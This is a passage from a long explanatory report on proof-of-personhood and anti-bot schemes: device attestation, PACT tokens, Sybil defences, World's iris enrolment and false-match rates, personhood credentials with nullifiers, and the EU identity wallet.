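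Cloudflare points out that an issuer can't revoke a blind token once a client has it, so a website that detects an attack can refuse one request but can't stop the attacker from using the rest of the batch. The client can't safely reuse a token on a second site, because the two sites would recognise its serial number. A limit of 100 tokens an hour therefore applies to the user's activity on all sites combined, and a platform can't set its own limit.

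Nothing in a blind token restricts it to humans. Cloudflare proposes that companies running AI agents act as attesters. A user would log in with the company, which would allow her agent, say, 100 tokens an hour. Websites could then slow down one abusive customer without blocking other customers whose agents run in the same data centre.

### Phone farms and agents on real phones

A phone farm is a collection of real phones operated by software, such as two hundred phones in a rack. At $100 a phone, a farm of 1,000 would cost $100,000, which a large marketing firm or a political campaign could afford.

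Device attestation would do little against such a farm if its phones were unmodified. Apple's count of attested keys can reveal when one device is attesting many copies of an app, but each phone in a farm only has to attest its own copy. A limit of one account per device would keep the farm to 1,000 accounts. This constrains an attacker more than if they could use emulated phones, which can be copied for free, but 1,000 accounts are still plenty for swaying a discussion.

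AI agents on the user's own phone are even harder to detect with these methods, because the phone and its owner both look normal. Attestation can correctly show that the phone and the app are genuine while an agent decides what to post.

An app can use Google's Play Integrity to check whether other apps on the phone have permissions that would let them control the phone or view its screen. This is probably the most relevant signal in either company's system for finding AI-run accounts, but it has three gaps. It can show that an app could control the phone, but not that the app wrote a particular post. It leaves out accessibility tools that Google has verified, because some disabled people need them to use a phone at all. And it can't detect an agent that runs on a server and sends the user text to paste.

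The signature on harbour_light's comment doesn't show who wrote it either, since the app signs whatever is in the text box. Requiring Face ID before each post would show at most that the phone's owner was nearby. Most platforms also accept posts from a web browser, where an agent can use an account its user has already logged in to. Strict checks in the app therefore achieve little unless the platform restricts its website too.

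### Real people with the wrong device

Device checks also reject people. Since May 2025, apps on Android 13 or later that use Play Integrity must come from Google Play, and the strict label depends on a recent security update, as Android Enterprise Community's *Google Play Integrity API behavioral changes* reports. Someone whose phone no longer gets updates can't get that label, and someone who has replaced the manufacturer's operating system may not get even the standard one. A platform that required the strict label would exclude these people but still admit a phone farm that uses new phones.

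The objection to attestation on the web is broader, because the web has so far let people choose their own software. In 2023, Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let websites request a signed statement about a visitor's browser, operating system and device. Mozilla argues that users would have lost control both to the attester, which would have decided which devices and operating systems to approve, and to each website, which would have decided which browsers to accept. If many sites had kept lists of approved browsers, a new browser would have found it very hard to attract users. Google abandoned the proposal later that year after public criticism.

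Mozilla makes a similar case against Apple's tokens, though the tokens reveal much less. A website that receives one learns that the visitor uses a device under Apple's rules. If websites came to rely on such tokens, people would need expensive hardware from one of a few companies to use the web normally. Other kinds of evidence, such as a paid subscription, can't easily replace the hardware, because the design is private only if the attester and the issuer don't collude. It may be reasonable to expect that of two large companies with a contract, but not of thousands of websites that could play either role.

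### Private Access Control Tokens

Mozilla's alternative is to limit how much each visitor can do, because bots do much of their damage through volume. A website that could enforce such a limit wouldn't need to know who the visitor is or what software she runs. The limit has to depend on something scarce, or an attacker will keep coming back as a new visitor. A phone number, a subscription or an account in good standing could serve instead of a phone.

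On 22 June 2026, Cloudflare announced that it was developing a protocol of this kind, called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), with the shopping platform Shopify and the makers of Chrome, Firefox and Edge (Tarre, 2026, *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard*). The technical design followed on 6 July in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), written by engineers from Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare. The design has three kinds of participant besides the website: Clients, Anchors and Moderators.

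An Anchor is an organisation that already knows the user in some way. Say that Marta pays for a VPN, which hides her network address and therefore often gets her blocked as a suspected bot. The VPN company acts as an Anchor and gives her browser a few single-use tokens called Endorsements. When she first visits a forum, her browser gives an Endorsement to the forum's Moderator and gets a Credential in return. The Moderator is the party that sets the limits, and it can be the forum itself or a service that many sites share.

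The exchange uses a zero-knowledge proof, so the Moderator learns that the Endorsement came from one of the Anchors it trusts, but not which one. Without the proof, the forum would learn that Marta subscribes to a VPN, and a list of all her Anchors might identify her. The protection is weaker when the Moderator trusts fewer Anchors, and if it trusts only one, it knows which Anchor the Endorsement came from.

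Unlike a blind token, a Credential has a hidden balance that the Moderator can change. On each visit, Marta's browser proves that the balance is high enough without revealing what it is. The Moderator can add to the balance if she behaves well or subtract from it if she floods the forum, and then returns a new Credential that nobody can link to the last one. The Moderator can shut her out by not returning a Credential, which solves the revocation problem of Privacy Pass. Schlesinger and colleagues intend the protocol to protect users even if Anchors and Moderators collude, although timing and network addresses can still identify someone.

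Hiding the Anchor limits the access a Moderator can give newcomers. The Moderator can't give a visitor with a paid subscription more initial access than one who has only solved a CAPTCHA, because the difference would reveal the Anchor. Mozilla concludes that everyone has to start with the access that the weakest Anchor justifies. A Moderator that accepts CAPTCHAs, which programs can now solve, would therefore have to give all newcomers very little access.

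### How PACT treats AI agents

PACT's technical design is less ambitious than Tarre's description of it as a way for a browser to show that a human is involved. Schlesinger (2026) reported that participants at a London workshop in May 2026 regarded AI agents in a browser as user agents, meaning software that acts for a user, as a browser does. An agent can carry its user's Credential, and Schlesinger and colleagues say the website can't then tell from the Credential whether the agent or the user is acting. If the agent misbehaves, the user's balance goes down.

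Alternatively, the company that runs an agent can set up its own Anchor. Websites could then decide whether to accept that company's agents. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), another draft from that July, builds on the same roles to authenticate bots. But this separates agents from people only if the agents use the Anchor meant for them, and a person who wants to pass off an agent as human would let it use her Credential.

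PACT doesn't limit people to one account either. A Moderator can refuse to accept the same Endorsement twice, but it can't tell that two Endorsements belong to one person. Schlesinger and colleagues calculate that someone with E Endorsements who can make X requests on each before the Moderator reacts can make X × E requests in total. With eight Endorsements and 50 requests on each, that's 400. This may be good enough to protect a shop from being overwhelmed. On a social platform, someone with eight Endorsements might be able to open eight accounts, and a few accounts that act slowly can do harm without ever exceeding a limit.

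### Criticism and current status

The security blog rud.is accepts most of PACT's cryptography but criticizes its politics, mainly over who gets to be an issuer (called an Anchor in the later terminology). It regards PACT as a new version of Web Environment Integrity because a small group of companies could still decide who counts as legitimate, even though the tokens now certify people instead of software. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare all have commercial reasons to want that role.

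The July design partly addresses this, because each Moderator chooses its own Anchors, any website could become an Anchor, and nobody needs a phone manufacturer's permission. But Schlesinger and colleagues concede that Moderators benefit from size, since a service that covers more sites can observe more behaviour and punish abuse on all of them at once. Large anti-bot companies such as Cloudflare would therefore start with an advantage.

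rud.is also expects a ratchet. At first a token only spares its holder a CAPTCHA. As more visitors carry tokens, each website has a reason to be slightly more suspicious of those who don't, until a visitor without one can barely get in, although nobody decided that. The blog lists archive crawlers, security researchers, Tor users and people with old hardware among the likely losers. Mozilla's answer is that a visitor without an Endorsement could still earn a Credential by solving a CAPTCHA or logging in, so she'd be no worse off than today. That holds only as long as websites keep those routes open, and the protocol can't force them to. The ratchet seems a plausible danger, particularly as CAPTCHAs become less useful.

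The last objection is the most relevant to AI-run accounts. If tokens are valuable, people will farm and sell them. Anchors would have to limit how many each person can get, and rud.is argues that the obvious way to enforce a limit is to tie tokens to attested hardware, which would bring back the attestation PACT was supposed to replace. Mozilla instead proposes finding careless Anchors by having browsers submit encrypted reports that reveal only the total abuse that came through each Anchor. In the July draft, the section on this feedback is still only a to-do note.

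PACT was not in operation on 31 July 2026, according to *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has opened a mailing list for it but has no working group. Three individuals wrote the architecture draft, which expires on 7 January 2027 unless they renew it. A companion draft at the IETF defines two protocols for Endorsements and three for Credentials.

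## How can a scheme check that each applicant is a new person?

PACT can't determine whether two Endorsements belong to the same person. A scheme meant to limit each person to one account has to detect duplicates at enrolment, the one-time check in which an issuer decides whether an applicant is a real person who hasn't already registered.

### What Douceur proved

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* considers a network of computers that can identify each other only through messages. Such networks often store copies of a file with several members, which gives no protection if one attacker is posing as all of them. Without a trusted authority, a computer can either test newcomers itself or rely on members it has already accepted to vouch for them.

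A scheme that tests applicants itself has to set a task that uses up a limited resource, such as a heavy calculation. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as ten members. If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer to pass any number of times, each under a new name.

Vouching doesn't ensure that each applicant is a new person. Suppose a forum admits anyone whom five members vouch for. Five dishonest members can vouch for any number of invented people. Even if members test applicants before vouching, one attacker with an ordinary computer can join under many names unless the members coordinate their tests. With 10,000 honest members, the attacker can pass five members' tests under one name, five other members' tests under a second name, and so on, up to 2,000 names.

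Douceur concludes that a network without an authority is safe only if everyone has nearly the same resources, everyone tests all newcomers at the same moment, and each newcomer needs more members to vouch for them than there are cheats. He considers these conditions unrealistic for a large network.

Douceur's proof assumes that the members have no physical knowledge of each other, so it doesn't rule out schemes in which someone meets applicants in person. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for an authority to tell people apart, and that in practice someone has to check applicants by hand or face to face.

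### What can stand for one person

An issuer needs something that each person has only one of, or can't cheaply get more of.

| Root of uniqueness | What the issuer checks | What a second enrolment takes | Who cannot enrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris scan | The applicant's eyes match nobody enrolled earlier | Another person's eyes, or a way to fool the scanner | People with no scanner nearby and some people with eye disorders |
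| Government document | The document is genuine and new to the issuer | A forgery, someone else's document or a second nationality | People without papers that the issuer accepts |
| Simultaneous test or meeting | The applicant takes part at a set time | Another person's time, or a program that passes the test | People who are at work, ill or too far away |
| Vouching | Enough members know the applicant | Accomplices, or members who are easy to deceive | People who know no members |
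| Phone number or paid account | The applicant controls the number or has paid | The price of another number or subscription | People who can't afford one or who share one |

With government documents, the state has already done most of the work of telling people apart. Adler and colleagues suggest that a state could give one personhood credential to each holder of a tax number, and the EU identity wallet could provide a similar basis. But even if each issuer gives a person only one credential, someone who qualifies with six issuers can open six accounts on a forum that accepts all six. A single worldwide issuer would avoid this, but Porcelli cites the designers of SybilGuard, an early defence against Sybil attacks, who thought it hard to establish one that every user would trust.

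A scheme can give all applicants puzzles at the same time, which applies Douceur's conditions to human attention because a person can work on only one set at a time. Idena, a blockchain project, verified people this way, though some of them later rented out their keys. The method needs puzzles that programs can't solve, and an attacker with a capable model can now run a thousand copies of it at once. In-person meetings avoid this weakness because, as Adler and colleagues argue, AI can't convincingly pass as a person offline. But the meetings would all have to take place at the same time, or an attacker could travel from one to the next.

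SybilGuard relies on social ties. It assumes that an attacker can easily create fake accounts but can't easily get honest people to befriend them. This assumption was safer before AI agents could keep up hundreds of friendly conversations at once.

A phone number or a paid account is the easiest root to deploy, but Porcelli objects that it costs an attacker no more than it costs an honest user. Meta, which lets people join Facebook with a phone number or an email address, estimates that about 10% of its monthly active users are duplicate accounts and about 4% are false accounts.

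### Faces and documents made by AI

Many services check documents remotely. The applicant sends a photo of an identity card and a selfie or short video, and the service checks that the card looks genuine, that the two faces match and that the person in the video is alive. An attacker can use AI to invent a face and put it on both a picture of a card and a video, so the faces match. Comparing the applicant with everyone already enrolled doesn't catch the fake, because an invented face is always new. If one such fake gets through, the attacker may need little more than computing time to enroll a thousand more.

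In 2024, Adler and colleagues listed live video calls and selfie checks with an identity document among the methods that often fail against highly capable AI. They urged institutions to reconsider their confidence in selfie checks without additional safeguards. Image and video generators have improved since, but it is uncertain how many fakes get past commercial checks. The success rate against one service may be a poor guide to the rate against another.

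A chip in the document makes forgery much harder. Modern passports have a chip containing data signed by the issuing state. A phone can read the chip and verify the signature, which an image generator can't forge. The attacker then needs a real document for each account, as well as a convincing video of its owner. But requiring a chip excludes people whose documents don't have one. The alternative is to make applicants appear in person, which avoids uploaded video.

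### How World enrols a person

World, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises in person. Its parent company, Tools for Humanity, built the Orb, a spherical scanner about the size of a football, to do this. WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of part of World's white paper, describes the procedure.

1. The Orb photographs the applicant's face and takes high-resolution infrared images of both eyes.
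2. A neural network labels each pixel as pupil, iris, white of the eye or eyelash. The software rejects images that are blurred or show too little of the iris. It then unrolls the ring of the iris into a rectangle, which cancels out the size of the pupil, the distance from the camera and the tilt of the head.
3. Filters measure the texture at each point of a grid laid over the rectangle. Each measurement gives two bits, which roughly record whether there is a line and whether there is an edge. The resulting iris code has more than 10,000 bits.
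4. Servers compare the code with the codes of everyone who enrolled earlier. If it matches none of them, the applicant gets a World ID.

The comparison uses the Hamming distance, the share of bits that differ. For example, 10110 and 10011 differ in two places out of five, so their distance is 0.4. Codes from two unrelated eyes differ in about half their bits, but the software tries several rotations and keeps the closest match, which lowers the average distance to 0.45. The chance of a distance below 0.38 is about 1 in 6 million. Two images of the same eye have a median distance of 0.08 if the Orb takes them in one session and 0.2 if they come from separate enrolments, often weeks apart. A threshold between 0.3 and 0.38 therefore separates same-eye pairs from different-eye pairs well.

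A string of random bits would also differ from every stored code in about half its bits, so it would count as a new person. The comparison can't show that a code came from an eye, so World relies on the Orb to recognise fakes and on nobody being able to submit codes without an Orb.

An attacker who can't fool the Orb can pay other people to be scanned, or buy their credentials afterwards. Fortune (2023) reported that black markets for World IDs had emerged by May 2023, when fewer than two million people had signed up.

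### What World deletes and what remains

Tools for Humanity says that the Orb holds the applicant's data only in temporary memory, then deletes all of it and leaves an encrypted copy on the user's device. World used to offer to store the images itself for users who asked.

The system has to keep the iris codes in some form, because its servers check each new applicant against them. Tools for Humanity used to run this check alone. In May 2024, according to a release on Business Wire, the Worldcoin Foundation split the codes into "secret shares" held by several parties and permanently deleted the codes from the previous system.

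A single digit shows the principle. To split a 7 among three servers, pick two digits at random, say 4 and 8, and choose a third so that the sum ends in 7. Here it is 5, because 4 + 8 + 5 = 17. Each server gets one digit, and any two of the digits together reveal nothing about the 7. The servers can still calculate with it. Suppose they also hold a 6, split into 9, 3 and 4. Each server adds its two digits, giving 13, 11 and 9. These sum to 33, which ends in 3, as does 7 + 6 = 13. A more elaborate version of this method lets servers compare two iris codes without any of them seeing either code.

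Least Authority's *World* (2024) reports an outside security audit of a three-server version. A newer version, released in 2025, also keeps the computed distances hidden and makes up to 50 million comparisons per second, according to Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025). At that speed, checking an applicant against 18 million people takes under half a second. Nethermind, a blockchain company, and groups at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the South Korean institute KAIST and UC Berkeley run the servers. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* reports that neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation runs a server.

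Splitting the iris codes among several operators is better than having one company hold readable codes, but it still relies on the operators not pooling their shares. Tools for Humanity told Fortune (2025) that it stores no biometric data, and Roberts (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, writes that the system creates no central database of individuals. Both descriptions are fair in that no single organisation should have a readable copy. But a record of every enrolled person's irises still exists in pieces, and has to exist for as long as World wants to recognise people who enrol twice.

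### The odds of a wrongful refusal

Every applicant faces a comparison with everyone else, so even very rare errors add up. Let f be the false-match rate, the probability that the codes of two different people match by chance. A comparison avoids this error with probability 1 − f. If N people have enrolled and the comparisons are independent, all of them avoid it with probability (1 − f)^N. The probability of wrongly refusing a new applicant is therefore

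1 − (1 − f)^N.

If f is one in a billion, an honest applicant's chance of being wrongly turned away is about 1.8% when 18 million people have enrolled and 63% when a billion have. By the time 18 million people had enrolled, the scheme would have turned away roughly 160,000 honest people. They would have trouble appealing, because each matches an anonymous code and can't identify the person it belongs to.

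Published false-match rates for iris scans vary widely. WorldDAO cites John Daugman, who invented the iris code, for a rate of 1.1 in ten million for one eye, and the electronics company NEC for a rate of one in a hundred million. Elsewhere it puts World's own rate at one in 40 trillion.

| False-match rate | Wrongful refusal at 18 million enrolled | At one billion enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 in ten million (Daugman, one eye) | 86% | Almost certain |
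| One in a hundred million (NEC, one eye) | 16% | Almost certain |
| One in a billion | 1.8% | 63% |
| One in 40 trillion (World) | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 40,000 |

The gap comes mainly from using both eyes. If the scheme refuses an applicant only when both irises match the same earlier person, and errors in the two eyes are independent, the rate for one eye is squared. Daugman's figure then becomes about one in 80 trillion, so World's figure is plausible. If World's figure is right, it has probably refused only about four people by mistake so far.

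However, World's own test can't confirm a rate that low. The system made no errors on 2.5 million pairs of images from 303 people. Even if all those pairs had been independent, that result would show only that the rate is probably below about one in a million. World acknowledges in its white paper that the dataset should be larger and more diverse.

The better evidence comes from the theory of iris codes. According to *Quick Primer*, the US standards agency NIST confirmed the theory's predicted false-match rates in a trillion comparisons. *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* reports that lowering the match threshold by 0.01 makes a false match nearly ten times rarer. For one eye, the odds are 1 in 1.5 billion at a threshold of 0.30 and 1 in 13 billion at 0.29. False matches accumulate if the threshold stays fixed, but an operator can lower the threshold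 as the database grows.

A stricter threshold also misses more people who really are enrolling twice. In a NIST test with 160,000 enrolled people, the most accurate search software raised a false alarm in one search out of 1,000 and missed one enrolled person in 150. Requiring both eyes to match makes misses more likely, since a cheat gets through if either eye fails to match. NEC's software misses 4.5% of matches for one eye at its very low false-match rate, and would miss nearly 9% with two eyes if the errors are independent. These figures are for people who cooperate with the camera, but a cheat can squint, come back another day and try again.

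### Who has enrolled, and who pays

World's published totals are hard to reconcile. Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million ‘verified humans’ amid continued legal blocks* reported the first ten million, and Fortune reported about 13 million in June 2025. In December 2025, a company release on Business Wire claimed "almost 20 million" verified World IDs, with someone verifying at an Orb every 3.6 seconds. That pace would add nearly nine million people a year. Yet Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported about 17.9 million in April, and an undated counter on Tools for Humanity's website shows 18,038,855. Eighteen million seems the safest figure. The December release probably rounded up generously, and growth has probably slowed.

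These people use World ID for free, and many received cryptocurrency for enrolling. The company now plans to charge the apps that check World IDs, while shrinking its presence in most of its markets, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*. When it launched a set of services for banks in October 2026, it named no bank as a customer, Torpey (2026) reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*.

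With fewer markets, fewer people could reach an Orb. The World ID app is available in more than 150 countries, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that the app's "Proof of Human" still requires a visit to an Orb. The app also holds other kinds of proof, and Axios reports that each client company chooses the level it requires, so a platform's users would need to know which level a World ID badge stands for. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* warns that eye disorders and pupils dilated by alcohol may make iris recognition less accurate.

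### Orders against World

Authorities in several countries have objected to how World enrols people. Spain and Portugal told it to stop collecting data in March 2024. In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning and called its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". Indonesia suspended World in May 2025. That same month, the High Court of Kenya told Worldcoin entities to erase all biometric data gathered from people there, because they had induced people to consent by offering tokens. The Philippines' privacy commission issued a cease-and-desist order in October 2025, finding that the tokens amounted to "undue influence". Some of these orders may have since lapsed or changed on appeal.

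World's public replies are mostly about storage. The company told Fortune that verification data stay on the user's phone, and that it was meeting the UK's data regulator before expanding there. Its product chief, Tiago Sada, told Fortune in 2026 that users don't have to give the company their photos and that everything is open source and auditable. Secret shares and deletion reduce the harm a leak could cause, but they don't address the Kenyan and Philippine objection that people who need money can't freely consent when someone offers it for a scan. World could meet that objection by no longer paying people, but they would then need another reason to visit an Orb.

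Dropping the iris scan wouldn't necessarily satisfy regulators either. Yoti stopped offering its digital identity app to new users in Spain on 10 September 2026, after the Spanish data protection authority fined it €950,000 over biometric data. Rijo (2026), in *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*, reports that existing users kept the app without updates and that an appeal could bring it back.

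## How can a person hold one account without giving a name?

Once an issuer has found that Alice hasn't enrolled before, it has to give her something she can show to other websites. If it gave her a certificate with a serial number, every site she joined would see the same number. Blind tokens avoid that, but a site can't tell whether two of them came from the same person, so it can't hold her to one account. To solve both problems, Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, which let a site recognise a returning holder without letting two sites discover that they share one.

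### Two requirements

An issuer gives each person at most one credential. The holder appears under a different pseudonym on each platform, and the platforms and the issuer cannot link these pseudonyms even if they collude.

To enforce the limit, the issuer must check for duplicates at enrolment and either make credentials expire or check from time to time that the original holder still has them. Otherwise, people could sell their credentials permanently. To protect privacy, the issuer should store as little as it can. A tax office, for example, can record that someone has enrolled with a tax number without recording which credential they received. It also has to be careful with issue times, which could link the credential back to the tax number.

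The limit applies to each issuer separately because Adler and colleagues reject both unlimited credentials, which would leave platforms unable to limit anyone's accounts, and a single worldwide issuer, which would leave people who distrust it with no alternative. Having several issuers gives people a choice. A forum can make it harder for them to collect multiple credentials by choosing issuers that serve different people, such as two states that issue credentials only to their own residents.

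Two of the three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive co-founded World, so they may have had a stake in the idea. They endorse no particular system, though, and disagree about whether to build on identity documents, biometrics or vouching.

### A code that works on one platform

Enrolment could begin on Alice's phone, which creates a random secret s and a matching public key. Once the issuer is satisfied that she is new, it adds her public key to a list of valid keys. When she signs up on a forum, her phone computes a code called a nullifier:

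n = F(s, platform, epoch).

The same inputs always give the same code, but without s nobody can feasibly predict the code or work backwards from it. Designers of electronic cash used similar codes to catch people who spent a digital coin twice.

The phone sends n to the forum with a zero-knowledge proof that s matches some public key on the issuer's list and that n comes from the same s. If the proof didn't link n to s, Alice could make up a new n whenever she wanted another account.

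A simple choice for F is to turn the platform's name into a number and raise it to the power of s. In a toy version, the nullifier is the remainder after dividing the result by 23. Suppose the forum's name becomes 3, the name of a support group for patients becomes 4, and Alice's secret is 7. On the forum, 3^7 = 2,187, so her nullifier is 2. In the support group, 4^7 = 16,384, so it is 8. Another user, whose secret is 5, gets 13 on the forum, because 3^5 = 243.

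With numbers this small, the two sites could work together to expose her. They would try each power of 3 until they got 2, which would show that the secret is 7, and then see that 4^7 gives the 8 on the support group's list. The numbers in a real scheme are too large for this search.

The formula for the nullifier must include the platform's name. The companion draft to the PACT architecture also defines a nullifier, but computes it from the credential and the epoch alone. Porcelli points out that this either lets sites recognise the same visitor or restricts her to one site per epoch. World includes the context in its nullifiers, so a person can use a World ID on many sites.

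If the epoch lasts a month, Alice's code changes every month. The platform can use that code to limit how many threads she starts in a month, but not to hold her to one account, because she could open a new one each month. A banned user could also return after a few weeks. A platform that wants one account per person has to make the epoch very long or leave it out.

### Alice signs up, tries again and gets banned

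Alice opens an account on the forum under the name greywren. The forum checks the proof, finds that nobody has used the code 2 before, and stores the code with the account. This shows that greywren belongs to someone on the issuer's list who did not already have an account on the forum. Alice uses a different name in the support group, which stores the code 8.

A week later, Alice tries to open a second forum account with a new email address and from a different network. Her phone can only produce the same code, 2, because she can't produce a valid proof for a different one. The forum finds the 2 in its records and refuses to open the account. It doesn't need to know who Alice is, since it only compares codes.

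Suppose greywren then floods the forum with spam. The forum closes her account and adds the 2 to a list of banned codes, so she can't return under a new username. She remains in the support group, and the forum can't warn the group about her because the 2 doesn't identify her there. That protects a patient with unpopular opinions, but also a swindler who moves between dating sites.

Such a ban is harsh if the forum has made a mistake. Adler and colleagues warn that this kind of enforcement would also catch people who break a rule by accident, so platforms should make their rules easy to find and understand. A forum could also let bans lapse or hear appeals, and it would need only the code to do either. A banned person with a credential from another issuer the forum accepts could return without an appeal.

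### One account, three or ten

A platform doesn't have to choose a limit of one. Adler and colleagues give the example of a site that allows each holder three verified accounts and can't tell which accounts belong together. One way to do this is to add a counter j to the formula:

n = F(s, platform, epoch, j).

Alice's phone must now also prove that j lies between 1 and the quota k. With k = 3, she has three valid codes, and the forum sees no connection between them.

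| | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People needed for 34 accounts, as in the Zurich experiment | 34 | 12 | 4 |
| People needed for 1,000 accounts | 1,000 | 334 | 100 |
| Accounts left to one person after a first ban | 0 | 2 | 9 |

With a quota of one account per platform, Alice has to write about her work, her politics and her illness from the same account if she discusses them all on one large platform. With a quota of three, she can keep these topics separate, but she could also use all three accounts to support her own side in an argument, and the platform couldn't detect this from the codes. With a quota of ten, a ban has little effect, and one person could run all four of the accounts that wrote almost a third of the comments on Moltbook.

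Several issuers multiply the quota: with four accepted issuers and k = 3, one person may have twelve accounts.

The platform could instead leave out the counter and accept the same code up to three times. It could then close all of Alice's accounts together, but it would know that they belonged to one person. A better compromise for a site like Reddit might be to use each community's name in place of the platform's. Alice would have one account in each community and nobody could link them, but she couldn't pose as several people in the same discussion.

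### What happens when she loses her phone

Alice's phone holds the secret s, so if she loses the phone, she needs a new credential. If the issuer recorded which public key is hers, it can replace the old key on its list with a new one. Otherwise it doesn't know which key to remove, and anyone who unlocks the lost phone can keep using her credential.

In both cases a new secret gives Alice new nullifiers, so the forum would treat her as a new user even if it had banned her. Someone who reported a loss every month could open twelve accounts a year under a quota of one. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that making replacements easy to get gives thieves less reason to steal credentials but weakens the limit of one per person.

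One suggestion for recovering a lost credential is to use backup codes or hardware tokens. Issuers could also make credentials valid for only a short time, so that someone who loses one doesn't have to wait long for a new one. The nullifiers would have to stay the same after each renewal, or everyone would count as a new person whenever their credential expired. A backup copy of the secret s would keep them the same.

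A stable nullifier could also help Alice get back into greywren if she has forgotten the password, since she could prove that she opened the account. *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials* (2025) describes account recovery through identity wallets as a real benefit for users and websites, which now depend on slow and inflexible support procedures. It mentions limiting troll accounts only as a possible secondary goal.

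### Later formal work

Crites, Kiayias and Sarencheh (2024) introduced a type of signature that allows each person at most one pseudonym per context. The version in *SyRA* (2025) suggests a solution to the problem of lost phones. The issuer applies a verifiable random function to an identifier Alice already has, such as a tax number. The output looks random, but the same identifier always gives the same output, and the issuer can prove that it calculated the output correctly. This output is Alice's secret key, so the issuer could recreate it if she lost her phone. Her phone uses another verifiable random function to turn the key and a platform's name into a pseudonym.

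If Alice enrols again with the same tax number, she gets the same key and therefore the same pseudonyms, including any banned ones. The issuer doesn't need a record of who has already enrolled, because nobody gains anything by enrolling twice. The drawback is that Alice can't simply replace the key if a thief copies it. Tax numbers are also easy to guess, so the scheme depends on a secret split among several issuers. If enough of them worked together, they could presumably compute Alice's key from her tax number and find her on every platform.

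Ordinary phones can handle the calculations. BISON, a protocol for logging in through an identity provider, uses four hashes and four elliptic curve multiplications to derive a pseudonym (Heher, More and Heimberger, 2025).

*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) defines more precisely what such a system should achieve. Cryptographers often do this by imagining a perfectly honest party that does the whole task, then proving that an attacker gains no more from the real protocol than from dealing with this party. The framework combines personhood credentials with relationship credentials, which people issue to each other. Alice could use these to show a new platform that real people know her, without revealing her account names on other platforms. An attacker would find it harder to invent people to vouch for them, because each invented person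 would also need a personhood credential.

Proofs of this kind cover the cryptography but can't show that an issuer checked its applicants properly.

### Limits that the proposal concedes

An issuer can cheat by adding keys of its own to the list. This is hard to notice because the scheme hides which key lies behind each account. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits. They also warn that a dishonest platform could ask users to upload a passport, supposedly to renew a credential, and so collect the names the scheme was designed to hide.

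A government could silence its critics by refusing them credentials. Even without such a policy, about 850 million people have no official identity document, so a scheme based on documents would exclude them at first. Readers might also discount posts from accounts without a credential, including posts by people with good reasons not to enrol.

The credential also doesn't show who is operating an account. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who lets an AI agent use their verified dating profile to deceive people. They reply that one profile does less harm than hundreds, which is true for most kinds of manipulation but doesn't help the person whom that profile deceives.

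### The European wallet

The EU is building much of what such a scheme needs. Its digital identity wallet, an app, contains person identification data (PID), a signed record of the holder's identity from a member state. EU rules require this record to be unique within the member state. Porcelli cites a discussion paper in which the European Commission accepts that having a PID would be enough to indicate a human user, provided a rate limit prevents re-use.

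Alice shouldn't simply show her PID to the forum. Her wallet can withhold her name and every other detail, but the signed record still looks the same each time she shows it, so two sites could tell that they had received the same record. The forum would also have to register before it could ask for her PID, under rules that apply from 24 December 2026.

EU law provides for pseudonyms. According to passages quoted in the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO response to EC on EUDI Draft Acts* (2024), very large platforms must accept the EU digital identity wallet from users who want to log in with it, must ask for no more data than the service needs, and should respect freely chosen pseudonyms. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes passwordless login, argued that a platform should be able to meet this duty by supporting pseudonymous login alone.

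Wallets must also be able to generate a pseudonym for a particular site. A draft of the rules would have let sites receive this pseudonym together with identity data. The digital rights group epicenter.works objected that logging in and identifying oneself are separate acts and need separate consent.

Alice's wallet pseudonym, however, is not a nullifier. It uses WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys, and isn't tied to her PID. She can have several pseudonyms on one site and delete any of them, which is good for her privacy but means the site can't use them to limit her accounts. According to Porcelli, the Commission has discussed pseudonyms with a fixed quota as a defence against troll farms, and the wallet's technical framework keeps them as a long-term requirement. The current design doesn't support them.

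### Longfellow proofs

Wallets may sooner stop sites from recognising a person by her record. Longfellow, a scheme by the cryptographers Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat, lets Alice prove in zero knowledge that she has a record with a valid signature from the state. The proof also shows that the record belongs to her device, has not expired and has not been revoked. The site doesn't see the record or the signature, so it can't use them to recognise her at her next visit. A phone can produce the proof in under a second.

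Longfellow works with the signatures states already use for mobile documents, so states don't have to reissue anything or change their systems. Many older anonymous credential schemes needed special signatures, so every issuing authority would have had to change how it signs.

But Porcelli identifies several gaps. The published version always discloses at least one attribute, such as a nationality or an age bracket, even though the site only needs proof that the record exists. It also produces no pseudonym, so one person could send the forum a thousand valid proofs and open a thousand accounts that appear to belong to different people. The EU's reference software includes Longfellow as an option for showing documents in person, but the reference app leaves it switched off.

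### What has been rolled out by December 2026

Each EU member state was supposed to offer a wallet by 24 December 2026. *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, from Estonia's information system authority (RIA), says that states had 24 months after the first detailed rules took effect and that people are free not to use a wallet.

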